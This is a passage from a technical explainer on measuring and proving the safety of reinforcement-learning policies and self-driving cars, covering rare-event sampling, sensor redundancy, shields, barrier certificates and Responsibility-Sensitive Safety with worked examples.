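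The new policy was meant to reach the goal faster. At each step, the software replaced the policy's action probabilities with the closest ones that satisfied the ratio limit, which took a few milliseconds. With α = 1.12, the guaranteed limit on failures rose to about 10%, and the average successful run shortened by 2.1%, from 14.0 steps to about 13.7. With α at about 1.25, the limit reached 100%, so it no longer guaranteed anything.

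The robot's real behaviour was much better than that. Cloete and colleagues ran the new policies 1,000 times at each setting, and the upper limits they calculated from those runs stayed at about 2.5% up to α = 1.25. One version of the new policy, trained with the ratio limit, still had an upper limit of about 2.5% at α = 100, where its successful runs were 14.3% shorter. The other version, trained without regard for the hazard, failed far more often at α = 100, where its average path crossed the hazard.

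At α = 100, the formula would multiply ε_base by 10⁴², so it can't explain why the first version remained safe. That policy probably stayed safe because of how it was trained, and the evidence for its safety comes from running it. For large changes, SPoRt is a useful training method, but developers still have to test the resulting policy.

With this method, a small change to a policy doesn't have to void the earlier evidence. Suppose developers want a 1% limit for every new version, with 21-step runs and a ratio of up to 1.12. They must then show that the base policy fails in at most about 0.1% of runs, which takes about 3,000 clean runs instead of 299. Those runs cover every policy within the ratio, so the method saves data once there are more than about ten versions to certify.

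Training can involve thousands of updates, but here they don't reduce the confidence as they do in the analysis by Mestres and colleagues. A single δ covers all the policies, as long as developers measure each one against the original base policy, not the previous version.

The premise still holds fully for changes that introduce new behaviour. If the base policy never takes some action and the new policy sometimes does, the ratio is infinite, so a base policy that always chooses the same action in each state can't be changed at all. Cloete and colleagues therefore need a base policy that acts somewhat randomly, which may be undesirable in a system that has to be safe.

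### Mapping where a trained policy is safe

A failure probability doesn't show developers which situations are dangerous. Prashant and Easwaran, whose method trains an agent further on states of doubtful safety, find those states with sampled barrier certificates. (Barrier functions can also support a proof of safety, but here the evidence comes only from samples.)

They first train an agent with PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, and record 1,000 runs of the resulting policy. They label each whole run as safe or unsafe, so they can use constraints that can't be checked from a single state, such as a limit on average speed. A second neural network compresses the images the agent sees into short lists of numbers. In this compressed space, they fit two linear functions, one giving a cautious estimate of the safe region and the other a generous one. The scenario approach then converts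 the number of violations into lower and upper bounds on the failure probability.

States between the two regions are doubtful. The agent continues training from starting states that are likely to lead to them, and the researchers then recalculate both limits for the new policy. They tested this on Ant, a simulated four-legged walker, and CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Each stage of training lasted 100,000 episodes, and δ was 0.001.

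| Limits on the failure probability | Ant | CartPole |
|---|---|---|
| After the first stage | 11% to 41% | 21% to 48% |
| After more ordinary training | 20% to 45% | 21% to 43% |
| After more training by the best rival method | 9% to 24% | 10% to 19% |
| After training on doubtful states | 9% to 18% | 10% to 15% |

The competing method in the table is curriculum adversarial training, which exposes the agent to increasingly difficult disturbances. Both methods produced narrower ranges than ordinary training, and Prashant and Easwaran report the narrowest ranges for theirs. On a scale from 0 to 1, their agents' rewards also improved from 0.62 to 0.94 on Ant and from 0.80 to 0.96 on CartPole.

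Even the best of these limits allows about one run in seven to fail. At the same confidence, 1,000 runs without a violation would have given a limit of 0.7%, so the number of samples is only part of the reason. The true limits may also be somewhat higher than the table shows. With one fitted parameter and no observed violations, the formula as printed gives a failure probability of zero, which no finite number of runs can establish.

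Developers who only want a limit on the failure probability would do better to freeze the policy and count failures in fresh runs. The certificates are more useful for finding weak spots during training. They also depend on the assumptions that every starting state is safe and that the recorded runs are representative of deployment.

### Changed conditions and failures nobody has seen

All of these guarantees assume that deployment resembles the conditions in which the data were collected. Testers can still bound the risk after a small change in the environment, because the argument behind SPoRt also applies to such changes. Suppose they know that the idle robot falls in 1.3% of ten-step runs when the chance of a gust, q, is 0.1, and q then rises to 0.11. No transition has become more than 1.1 times as likely, so the fall rate can't exceed 1.3% × 1.1¹⁰, or about 3.3%, and is actually 1.8%.

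This argument requires knowing how much the environment can change, and the data from the old environment don't provide that. If the new weather includes gusts that push the robot two cells, which never happened in the old weather, the ratio is infinite and the old runs put no limit on the fall rate.

Even when nothing changes, failures much rarer than one in n will probably be missing from the data. A violent gust that occurs once in a million steps has about a 0.5% chance of appearing among the 5,400 samples in the scenario example. At ten steps a second, a robot would meet one about every 28 hours. The invariant set in Wu and colleagues' method would protect a robot already inside it from that gust, but only if the designers had included gusts that strong in the range of possible disturbances.

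## Getting more evidence about rare failures from each trial

In a simulator, testers can make rare gusts common, observe how the policy responds, and then adjust the results to reflect how often those gusts really occur. They need fewer runs to support an equally strict claim because they use knowledge that a count of passes and failures leaves out, such as how likely each gust is or how the parts of the system fit together. That knowledge may be wrong, so each method needs its own checks.

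### Making failures common and correcting for it

Measuring a failure probability to within 10% takes about a hundred failures. If p is one in a million, plain sampling needs about 10⁸ runs to produce that many. Importance sampling can need far fewer:

1. Write down how likely each disturbance is in reality.
2. Choose different probabilities that make failures more common.
3. Run the policy under the altered probabilities.
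4. Give each failed run a weight, which is the probability of its disturbances in reality divided by their probability in the altered simulation.
5. Add up the weights and divide by the total number of runs, including those without a failure.

On average, the result equals the real failure probability, provided that every real failure can also happen in the altered simulation. Suppose failures have a real probability of one in a million but occur in one in ten altered runs, and all have the same weight. That weight must be 10⁻⁵, because failures are 100,000 times as common in the altered simulation. The relative error after n runs is √(0.9/(0.1n)), or 3/√n, so 900 runs reduce it to 10%.

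If the chance of a gust at each step on the walkway is q = 0.01, the idle robot falls in about two ten-step runs in a million. Plain sampling would take 50 million runs to measure that rate to within 10%. If the testers raise the chance of a gust to 0.4, the robot falls in 62% of runs. A run that ends with a fall on the tenth step contains four gusts and six calm steps. Each gust is one fortieth as likely in reality as in the test, and each calm step is 1.65 times as likely, so the run's weight is (1/40)⁴ × 1.65⁶, or about 8 × 10⁻⁶. The weights vary from run to run, but about 160 runs are enough to measure the real fall rate to within 10%.

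This works only if the testers know q. If q is really 0.02, the true fall rate is about fifteen times their estimate, and more simulated runs won't reveal the mistake. But q is much easier to measure than the fall rate. Seventeen minutes of wind at ten steps a second contain about a hundred gusts. That is enough to measure q to within about 10%, and so to estimate the fall rate to within a factor of about 1.5.

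The estimate can be further off if the testers forget to make one type of failure more common. Suppose that once in a million steps, a violent gust throws the robot off, whichever cell it is in. Over ten steps, this adds about 10⁻⁵ to the failure probability, five times as much as the ordinary gusts contribute. If the altered simulation leaves violent gusts at their natural rate, 160 runs have less than a 0.2% chance of containing one. The testers will almost certainly report two falls per million runs, give or take 10%, when the true figure is twelve. The margin of error won't reveal the mistake, because it is calculated from the same runs. If a violent gust strikes on the first step of a run, that run has a weight of 1, and the estimate jumps to about 0.6%, about 500 times the true rate.

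*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to rare harmful outputs of language models, calls this problem under-coverage. It warns that an estimate can collapse even when failures have become more frequent.

Testers can guard against this by drawing some of the runs from ordinary conditions. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) do this when choosing training scenarios for robots. If a tenth of the scenarios come from the ordinary distribution, no scenario's weight can exceed ten. This limits the effect of one surprising run, but unforeseen failures are still as rare in that tenth as in plain sampling. If the testers alter every step of a run, its weight is a product of many ratios and can still become very large, for the same reason that SPoRt's limit loosens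 on long runs.

The margin of error is also only approximate when there are few runs. In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) propose an importance-sampling estimator with a PAC guarantee that holds for a finite number of samples.

He and colleagues train policies on their altered scenarios. These policies failed 59–67% less often than the baselines on walking and manipulation tasks, and 8–25% less often on benchmarks for models that turn images and instructions into robot actions. In a small classification experiment, however, they made the rare training examples more varied and the ordinary ones less varied. Accuracy on unfamiliar rare cases rose from 45% to 77%, but accuracy on ordinary cases fell from 92% to 71%. In most of their systems, the robot therefore keeps its original policy and switches to the specially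 trained one only when a learned risk score is high.

### Restarting runs that come close to failure

Multilevel splitting leaves the probabilities unchanged and copies the runs that get closest to failure. The idle robot has to pass through cells 5, 6 and 7 before ordinary gusts can push it off. With q = 0.01, about 9.6% of ten-step runs reach cell 5. When a run reaches cell 5, the testers save its state, including the number of steps left. They then start many new runs from the saved states, and about 4.5% of these reach cell 6. They repeat the procedure and find that 2.7% of runs from cell 6 reach cell 7, and 1.8% of runs from cell 7 end in a fall. Multiplying the four fractions gives about two falls per million runs.

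If a one-in-a-million failure has six such stages, each with a one-in-ten chance of reaching the next, about 5,400 runs per stage give a 10% error. That is about 32,000 runs in total instead of 100 million. This calculation assumes the restarted runs are independent, which is optimistic when many of them start from the same few states.

Splitting needs a simulator that can save and restore any situation, and a measure of how close a run is to failure. It doesn't help with failures that happen without warning. A violent gust that throws the robot off directly from cell 4 skips the intermediate stages, so splitting produces this failure no more often than plain sampling does.

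*Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) presents a related algorithm that adapts a mixture of altered distributions, which helps when a system can fail in several unrelated ways. In numerical examples, the algorithm accurately estimated failure probabilities from 10⁻² down to 10⁻⁵, and its advantage over two rival methods grew as failures became rarer. Even the lowest of these probabilities is far above the 10⁻⁹ per hour that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want for cars.

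### Searching for failures

Developers often just want to find failures so they can fix them. Dietrich and colleagues call this falsification and distinguish it from estimating a failure probability.

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tests two search methods on the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In the simulation, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck while random errors distort the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. Adaptive stress testing (AST) trains a second reinforcement-learning agent to choose the errors. AST rewards this agent for choosing likely errors and penalises it if the run ends without a collision. Diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS) trains a generative model on the 30% of error patterns that brought the truck closest to the other vehicle, uses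 it to generate new patterns, and repeats.

| Method | Runs | Share ending in a collision | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 2,000 | 0% | – |
| AST | 300 | 95% | 2 cents |
| DiFS | 300 | 3% | 52 cents |

By the rule of three, the 2,000 collision-free runs rule out collision rates above 0.15%. AST therefore produced collisions at least 600 times as often as plain sampling would, and DiFS at least 20 times as often, although each first needed 1,000 training runs. Most earlier tests were easier because they used simple academic driving models, one of which crashed in 40% of plain runs.

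AST's 95% measures how well the search works, but it can't show how often the truck would crash, because the search chose the errors. The errors behind AST's collisions were also much less likely than those behind DiFS's, and Warner and colleagues warn that AST can keep finding the same pattern. To turn such results into a failure rate, testers would need to weight each failure correctly and have some assurance that the search had covered every type. A search that finds no failures doesn't put an upper limit on the rate either, because it may have looked in the wrong places.

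The failures are still useful for repairs. Warner and colleagues sorted AST's collisions into three recurring patterns, and replaying the patterns reproduced the collisions. They found that errors in the other vehicle's distance along the road mattered more than errors in its sideways position.

### Whether to trust the simulator

All three methods require control over what happens to the policy, which usually means using a simulator. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued in 2017 that validating a simulator is as hard as validating the car. Suppose testers run a policy π both in a simulator and on real roads, and the accident rates agree to within 10⁻⁹ per hour. Establishing that would take billions of hours of real driving. The developers then switch to a new policy, π′, which has a 10⁻⁸ chance per hour of doing something odd that confuses human drivers and causes an accident. Because π never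 did this, the simulator may not model how drivers react. The simulator can therefore be extremely accurate for π and still miss an accident rate ten times the target for π′.

In *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020) also consider it unclear whether anyone can build a sufficiently accurate model and justify relying on it.

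The 2017 argument applies only where the surroundings react to the policy. The walkway does not react, so a simulator with the correct q is accurate for every policy. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rely on a similar point when they propose testing a car's sensing system on recordings of human drivers. They expect any reasonable driving policy to have only a minor effect on what the sensors detect. By their own reasoning, though, a difference that arises once in a hundred million hours could matter.

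Developers can also limit how much the policy changes. SPoRt's ratio limit would rule out the odd manoeuvre, but it also restricts improvements. The developers still need real-world evidence about the old policy.

An inaccurate simulator can still provide evidence of safety if it is always harsher than reality. Real sensor errors are expensive to measure and differ between sensor designs, so Warner and colleagues simulate errors as large as a specification allows. A truck whose sensors meet the specification should then be at least as safe as the simulated one, assuming that smaller errors never make it less safe. Simulating human drivers this way is harder, because someone has to decide how badly people might react to a manoeuvre they have never seen.

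A simulator doesn't have to be as realistic to find a fault as it does to estimate a failure rate. If a search in simulation produces a collision, engineers can try to recreate that situation on a test track without knowing how often it would occur in traffic.

### Near-misses and minor crashes

Testers can also count related events that are already frequent. *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (Bishop, 2016), a mailing-list response to the RAND study, suggests counting crashes instead of deaths, which by Bishop's reading would take only about a million miles. Seat belts and air bags would still prevent deaths in many of those crashes. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) estimates that counting injuries instead of deaths in Germany reduces the data needed by a factor of about a hundred.

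A low crash rate implies a low death rate only if crashes don't become deadlier. In the US figures that Kalra and Paddock used, there was one death for every 174 reported crashes. If driverless cars crashed half as often but each crash was three times as likely to kill someone, there would be 50% more deaths. Testers would have to observe about a hundred deaths to measure the fatal share of crashes to within 10%, as many as they would need to measure the death rate directly.

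Near-misses raise the same problem. In 300 DiFS runs, Warner and colleagues counted nine collisions and ten near-misses, where vehicles came within 1.5 seconds of a collision but avoided it. Vehicles that did collide had crossed that threshold 2.2 seconds earlier on average, so it can give useful warning.

But a safe policy and a dangerous one can have the same near-miss count. Suppose testers on the walkway count a run as a near-miss if the robot reaches cell 7. With q = 0.01, the idle robot reaches it in about one ten-step run in 9,000, which is 57 times as often as it falls. The careful robot never falls, but it reaches cell 7 equally often because both robots stay put in cells 4 to 6.

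Companies testing driverless cars often report disengagements, occasions when a safety driver had to take over. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues object that a car can avoid disengagements by driving on easy roads. They also doubt that the relationship between near-accidents and accidents holds in rare, difficult cases. That doubt seems reasonable, because a car that fails to detect an obstacle may show no sign of trouble until the collision.

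### Two sensing channels that have to fail together

Engineers can also design a car so that one sensing failure isn't enough to cause an accident. Suppose a car has two sensing channels, one using only cameras and the other using radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and either channel can keep the car safe if the other fails. If each fails with probability 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour with probability (3.2 × 10⁻⁵)², or about 10⁻⁹. By the 3/p rule, testers need about 10⁵ failure-free hours for each channel, compared with three billion if they test the sensing system as a whole.

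Mobileye's *True Redundancy*, which describes the company's own system, likewise claims that tens of thousands of hours per channel can replace hundreds of millions of hours for a conventional system. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) explains that the channels have to be separate because, if the car combines its camera, radar and lidar data into one, the sensors may overlap but aren't independent.

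The 2017 proposal by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues has three subsystems and follows the majority. It covers two kinds of mistake, misses (overlooking a danger) and ghosts (reporting a danger that doesn't exist, which can make the car brake suddenly in front of another). The majority can be wrong only if at least two subsystems make the same kind of mistake. Suppose each subsystem makes each kind with probability at most p, and any two make the same kind together with probability at most cp². There are three pairs of subsystems and two kinds of mistake, so the total probability is at most

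6cp²

If the subsystems are independent, c is 1, and reaching 10⁻⁹ per hour requires a p of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵. Showing that a subsystem meets this requirement takes about 230,000 failure-free hours.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that c should be small because different sensors have different weaknesses. Bad weather affects cameras but not radar, while irrelevant metal objects can confuse radar but not cameras. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but a camera might miss an object while lidar might report one that isn't there, so their mistakes would differ.

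Koopman doubted that lidar and radar failures would be as independent as this argument assumes, according to MacSurfer's *Intel's Mobileye wants to dominate driverless cars*. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives the example of a stationary object, which both sensors may miss because their software sometimes struggles to distinguish it from the background. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds that software faults can delay or corrupt data before the car combines it, and that calibration faults can shift measured positions while every sensor still appears healthy.

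Even a few shared failures make a large difference. If one channel failure in 1,000 has a cause that also disables the other channel, these shared failures alone occur 3.2 × 10⁻⁸ times per hour, 32 times the target rate. To meet the target, each channel's failure rate would have to be about 10⁻⁶ per hour, which takes three million hours to show. That is far less than the three billion hours needed without redundancy, but with this share of common causes, redundancy can't reduce the requirement by more than a factor of 1,000.

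Gottschalk and colleagues express this with the correlation ρ between the two channels' failures, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always fail together. When both channels have the same small failure probability p, the system's failure probability is

p_system ≈ ρp + p²

By one estimate, testing a single perception system directly would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled images. Using two independent systems would reduce that to about 52 million, but a correlation of only 0.01 between them would raise the number to about 37 billion.

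The correlations in their experiments were much higher. They trained pairs of small neural networks to classify handwritten letters and small photographs. When both networks in a pair learned from the same images, their errors had a correlation of about 0.71 for letters and 0.74 for photographs. With separate training images, the correlations were about 0.58 and 0.65. Using different network designs made almost no difference. Training the networks to make different mistakes could reduce the average correlation to zero, but also made each network less accurate.

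Those networks misclassified between 9% and 34% of the images, so their errors may be a poor guide to the errors of channels that fail once in 30,000 hours. Gottschalk and colleagues also caution that the results don't apply directly to sensors as different as cameras, lidar and radar. But the experiments show that building two systems separately isn't enough to make their errors independent.

### Why independence is hard to test

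If the two channels are independent, then when one fails, the other should fail only 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ of the time. To show that with 95% confidence, testers would need to see one channel fail about 95,000 times while the other worked every time. A channel that fails 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ times per hour takes three billion hours to produce that many failures, as long as it would take to test the whole system directly. Gottschalk and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a formula for the number of samples needed to show that a correlation is close enough to zero.

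Testing both channels together for the 10⁵ hours that each one needs would provide almost no evidence about whether they fail together. If one failure in 1,000 has a common cause, testers would have only about a 0.3% chance of seeing a joint failure in that time.

Testers could instead provoke failures in one channel, for example by covering a camera with mud or testing in thick fog, and check whether the other channel still works. This can produce thousands of channel failures quickly, but only from causes someone has thought of.

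Testers don't have to show that failures are independent if they assume the worst about how failures depend on each other. Vaicenavicius and colleagues give the example of a car braking for stationary objects. As the car approaches an object, its perception system estimates the distance several times, and the car hits the object only if every estimate fails to trigger the brakes in time. Testers could multiply the failure probabilities if the estimates failed independently, but Vaicenavicius and colleagues allow for the possibility that whenever the most reliable estimate fails, all the others fail too. The chance of hitting an object is then at most the failure probability of that one estimate. If there is less than one object per 100 kilometres and that probability is below one in 1,000, the car has less than one collision per 100,000 kilometres on average.

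Showing that collision rate directly would take about 300,000 kilometres without a collision, while showing the perception system's failure rate takes about 3,000 objects without a failure. Under the assumed limit of one object per 100 kilometres, a car would have to drive at least 300,000 kilometres to meet 3,000 objects, so testing perception separately saves driving only if testers can put objects in the car's path or use existing recordings. When testers change the perception system, they can also reuse the data on how often objects appear. However, the test objects have to be representative of what the car will meet on real roads, including objects the testers didn't think of.

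## Proving safety from a model of the environment

On the walkway, the wind can gust or stay calm at each step, so a hundred-step mission has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible wind sequences, too many to test. A proof only needs to check single steps. The robot has seven positions and three actions, and each of the 21 combinations has two outcomes, one with a gust and one without. If checking these 42 outcomes shows that the robot can always get from one allowed position to another, the result holds for wind sequences of any length.

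Like the earlier proof for the careful robot, this check requires knowing how far a gust can push the robot but not how often gusts occur.

### Deleting states until the rest are safe

It isn't enough for the agent to be in a safe state now. A car one metre from a wall at 100 km/h is still undamaged, but the driver can't prevent the crash. A proof needs an invariant set, in which every state offers an action that keeps the agent in the set whatever the modelled disturbances do. A simple algorithm finds the largest one:

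1. Start with the whole safe set.
2. Delete every state in which each action could lead outside the current set.
3. Repeat step 2 on the smaller set until there is nothing left to delete.

In symbols, W₀ is the safe set, and Wₖ₊₁ contains the states in Wₖ that have at least one action whose possible next states are all in Wₖ. The algorithm stops because each round except the last removes at least one state. From any removed state, the disturbances can force a failure whatever the agent does.

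Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, treat safety as a game between the agent and its environment. They work backward from the unsafe states, adding every state from which the environment can force the agent into one. The running time is proportional to the size of the graph of states and transitions.

On the walkway, the table shows where the robot can land, with falls in bold.

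| Position | Move left | Stay | Move right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0** or 1 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 2 to 5 | On the walkway | On the walkway | On the walkway |
| 6 | 5 or 6 | 6 or 7 | 7 or **8** |
| 7 | 6 or 7 | 7 or **8** | **8** |

Only four of the 21 combinations of position and action are dangerous: moving left at 1, moving right at 6, and staying or moving right at 7. Every position still has at least one action that can't lead to a fall, so the algorithm removes none of the seven in the first round and stops.

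The guarantee holds without a time limit, by induction. The robot starts in cell 4, which is in the set. If it is in the set at one step and avoids the four dangerous combinations, it is still in the set at the next. It is therefore in the set at every step.

If each gust pushes the robot two cells instead, no invariant set exists, because steady gusts would carry the robot one cell to the right at every step even if it always moved left. The first round removes cell 7, because a robot that moves left from there can still land on 8. The second round removes cell 6, because no action there is certain to keep the robot within the remaining cells. The next three rounds remove cells 5, 4 and 3 in turn, and the sixth removes 1 and 2 together.

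### Putting a shield around the agent

Designers can use an invariant set to build a shield, which allows any action that is sure to keep the agent in the set and blocks the rest. On the walkway, the shield blocks four combinations and allows the other 17. With the idle robot, which always stays put, the shield intervenes only in cell 7, where moving left is the only permitted action. The shielded idle robot therefore behaves exactly like the careful robot.

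The proof applies to any policy inside the shield, so developers can update the policy without collecting new evidence. The proof also covers training, including the first episode.

Koenighofer and colleagues describe two ways to connect a shield to a learning algorithm. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from, which requires an algorithm that can accept such a list. A post-shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces any dangerous choice. It works with any algorithm but can mislead the agent about which action earned a reward. Suppose the robot chooses to stay in cell 7 and the shield moves it left instead. If the algorithm credits the resulting reward to staying, the robot learns that staying in cell 7 is good. Koenighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the reward to the shield's replacement action.

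The shield normally has to remain in place after training, because an agent that was never allowed to try a dangerous action has had no chance to learn that the action is dangerous.

One experiment tested a pre-shield on a simulated delivery drone that shared a small grid world with a second drone. The shield was designed on the assumption that the second drone was trying to cause a collision, so that the safety guarantee would hold however that drone behaved. Over five training runs, the shielded agent never violated the safety requirement and learned the task in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent took. The unshielded agent eventually reached a similar reward, but only after many collisions.

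*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes a similar experiment, also averaged over five runs, in which the agent had to reach a goal without an adversary catching it. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded agent never learned to avoid the adversary well and its reward stayed low.

Five runs in a small grid world are weak evidence of how much time shielding would save elsewhere. But the safety result doesn't depend on the number of runs, because it follows from the proof as long as the model and software are correct.

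Shielding can help learning because the agent wastes less time on dangerous actions and doesn't have to work out how to avoid them. But a strict shield may also hinder learning by keeping the agent away from states where it would learn something useful.

The shield also needs the current state as input. *Towards Responsible AI*, a 2025 thesis, develops shields for agents whose observations arrive late and reports tests of them in a driving simulator. Such a shield can only allow actions that are safe in every state the agent might be in. If the robot could be in either cell 6 or cell 7, it has to move left, because staying is safe only in cell 6.

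### Allowing a small risk

A shield of this kind treats a once-in-a-century gust like one that comes every second, so it may find no safe action. A probabilistic shield allows some risk. For each action, it calculates the chance of a failure within h steps, assuming the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards. It then blocks every action whose risk is above a threshold.

Take the walkway with two-cell gusts, each step having a 10% chance of one. With h = 2, the risks near the right-hand end are:

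| Position | Move left | Stay | Move right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1% | 10% | 19% |
| 7 | 10% | 19% | 100% |

With a threshold of 5%, the shield allows only a move left from cell 6. No action in cell 7 meets the threshold, so the shield that Pranger and Könighofer describe allows the least risky one, which is again to move left.

In a second drone experiment, Koenighofer and colleagues gave the wind a 5% chance of displacing the drone and set h to 20. They compared shields with thresholds of 0%, 3% and 5% against having no shield. Lower thresholds led to fewer violations. At 3% or 5%, the drone learned faster and earned more reward than it did without a shield. At 0%, it had to fly all the way round a building, which lowered its final reward.

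Pranger and Könighofer found a similar benefit on a slippery path beside lava, where the agent had a 10% chance of sliding sideways. With a shield set to thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, the agent earned a high reward early in training and had few accidents. Without a shield, it also learned to earn a reasonable reward but slid into the lava throughout training.

A threshold for each action doesn't limit the risk of the whole mission. Koenighofer and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that repeatedly chooses between a risky action and a safe one. Suppose the risky action fails 10% of the time, the safe one never fails, and the limit is a 10% chance of failure within four steps. The shield allows the risky action at the first step because the agent could take the safe action from then on. If the agent survives, the shield allows the risky action again at the next step for the same reason.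 An agent that takes the risky action at all four steps has a 34% chance of failing.

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, solve this by giving the agent a risk budget for the entire run. The budget starts at the largest acceptable probability of ever failing. Before each action, the agent assigns a new budget to every state it might reach, subject to two rules:

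- The average of the new budgets, weighted by the probability of reaching each state, can't exceed the current budget.
- No state can have a budget below the lowest probability of failure that any policy could achieve from there.

A failed state has a failure probability of 1, so it needs a budget of 1. In the example, taking the risky action once uses up the whole 10% budget, since 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1. If the agent survives, its budget is zero and it can't take any further risk. In general, the average budget never rises and every failed run ends with a budget of 1, so the probability of failure can't exceed the starting budget.

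To apply the second rule, the designers must calculate the lowest achievable failure probability from every state. The usual method, value iteration, starts from an estimate of zero and works upwards, so stopping early would make states look safer than they are. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a version that also calculates an upper limit on this probability, and they base the shield on that limit.

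They tested the method on tasks that included these:

| Task | States in the safety model | Limit on failure probability | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid with bombs | 81 | 5% | 25,000 |
| Crossing a bridge over lava | 400 | 1% | 200,000 |
| Managing a video buffer | 462 | 0.1% | 25,000 |
| Larger grid with bombs | 900 | 5% | 100,000 |
| Pac-Man with one ghost | Over 100,000 | 1% | 500,000 |

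The shielded agent stayed within its safety limit throughout training and testing in every task. It usually learned slightly more slowly than an unshielded agent using the same algorithm, PPO. It learned much more slowly on the bridge tasks, because the direct route was too risky and it had to find another. It earned more reward in every task than CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, two popular algorithms for constrained MDPs. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suggest that those algorithms learn slowly when the safety limit is very strict.

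The video-buffer task shows how much data a proof can save. Training took 25,000 steps, or about 625 runs of 40 steps. Testing a single frozen policy against the same 0.1% limit would take about 3,000 runs without a failure, nearly five times as many as training.

The budget is valid only if the transition probabilities are correct. People seldom know these probabilities in practice, as Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues note in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

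### Barrier certificates

The deletion algorithm needs a finite list of states, but the position and speed of a real car vary continuously. A barrier certificate describes the invariant set with a function instead. The function B gives each state a number and has three properties:

- B is zero or negative in every starting state.
- B is positive in every unsafe state.
- If B is zero or negative now, no modelled disturbance can make it positive at the next step.

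The same induction then shows that the system never leaves the set of states where B is zero or negative, so this set is invariant. If only some actions have the third property, but each state in the set has at least one that does, B is a control barrier function. Designers can use it as a shield that allows only those actions.

For a car heading towards a wall, a suitable function is the stopping distance minus the distance to the wall:

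B = v²/(2b) − d

Here v is the car's speed, b is its braking rate and d is the distance to the wall. At 20 m/s, a car braking at 4 m/s² needs 50 metres to stop. Under full braking, the stopping distance and the distance to the wall shrink at the same rate, so B doesn't rise. The shield can let the agent take any action while B is negative, then brake when B reaches zero. This simple version assumes the brakes respond instantly.

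Finding such a function is much harder for complicated systems. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) explains that one standard method, sum-of-squares optimisation, generally works only when the dynamics, controls and barrier are polynomials. Designers can instead train a neural network as the barrier, but proving that it has the required properties takes a lot of computation. Fitting certificates to samples, as Wu and colleagues do, avoids some of this work but gives a weaker guarantee.

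### A safe following distance

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a formal alternative to estimating safety from miles driven. Its simplest rule sets the distance a car must keep from the one in front.

The rule assumes a particular worst case. The lead car brakes as hard as the model allows. The car behind accelerates as hard as the model allows during its response time, then brakes at a guaranteed minimum rate. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that it needs a gap of at least

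d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)²/(2b) − u²/(2c)

or zero if this is negative. Here v and u are the speeds of the rear and lead cars, t is the response time, a is the greatest acceleration during that time, b is the rear car's minimum braking and c is the lead car's maximum braking. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before braking, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the lead car's braking distance.

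Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with t = 1 second, a = 3 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and c = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 21.5 metres and reaches 23 m/s before it brakes. It then needs 66.1 metres to stop, while the lead car needs 25 metres. The safe distance is therefore 21.5 + 66.1 − 25, or about 63 metres.

| Change to the example | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 63 m |
| Response time of half a second | 43 m |
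| Rear car guarantees braking of 8 m/s² | 30 m |
| Lead car can stop instantly | 88 m |

The last row shows the most cautious assumption, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject it because the large gaps it requires would disrupt traffic. They want regulators to set the values, since a driver can't know exactly how hard the car ahead can brake.

When the gap becomes too small, the rear car may take its response time before braking, but must then brake until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Once stopped, it can't start again until the gap is safe. The proof starts at the instant the gap becomes too small, when it is still just large enough for the required response to prevent a collision. The car therefore either regains a safe gap or stops without hitting the car in front, and the same argument applies the next time the gap becomes too small.

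The car can still be in a crash, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway can't always escape if one of them swerves into it. RSS is designed to ensure that a car never causes an accident, and it has further rules for cutting in, right of way and limited visibility. If every road user followed the rules and the assumptions held, there would be no accidents.

### Bounding the chance of ever failing

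A barrier certificate must hold under every modelled disturbance, so none can exist for the walkway with two-cell gusts. But suppose the robot only has to get from cell 4 to a charger in cell 1, where it is safe from the wind. It moves one cell left at every step, and each step has a 10% chance of a gust that pushes it two cells right. Each step therefore leaves it one cell further left 90% of the time and one cell further right 10% of the time.

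Give each position a score V that is 1 in cell 4 and becomes eight times larger with each cell to the right. The score at position 8, where the robot falls, is 8⁴ = 4,096. After one step, the expected score is

(0.9 × ⅛ + 0.1 × 8) × V = 0.9125V

The score decreases by about 9% on average at each step. If the robot had more than a 1 in 4,096 chance of ever falling, those falls alone would bring its average score above 1, which is impossible because the average starts at 1 and only decreases. Its chance of falling is therefore at most 0.024% (its exact chance is 0.015%). Establishing the same limit by testing would take about 12,300 journeys without a fall.

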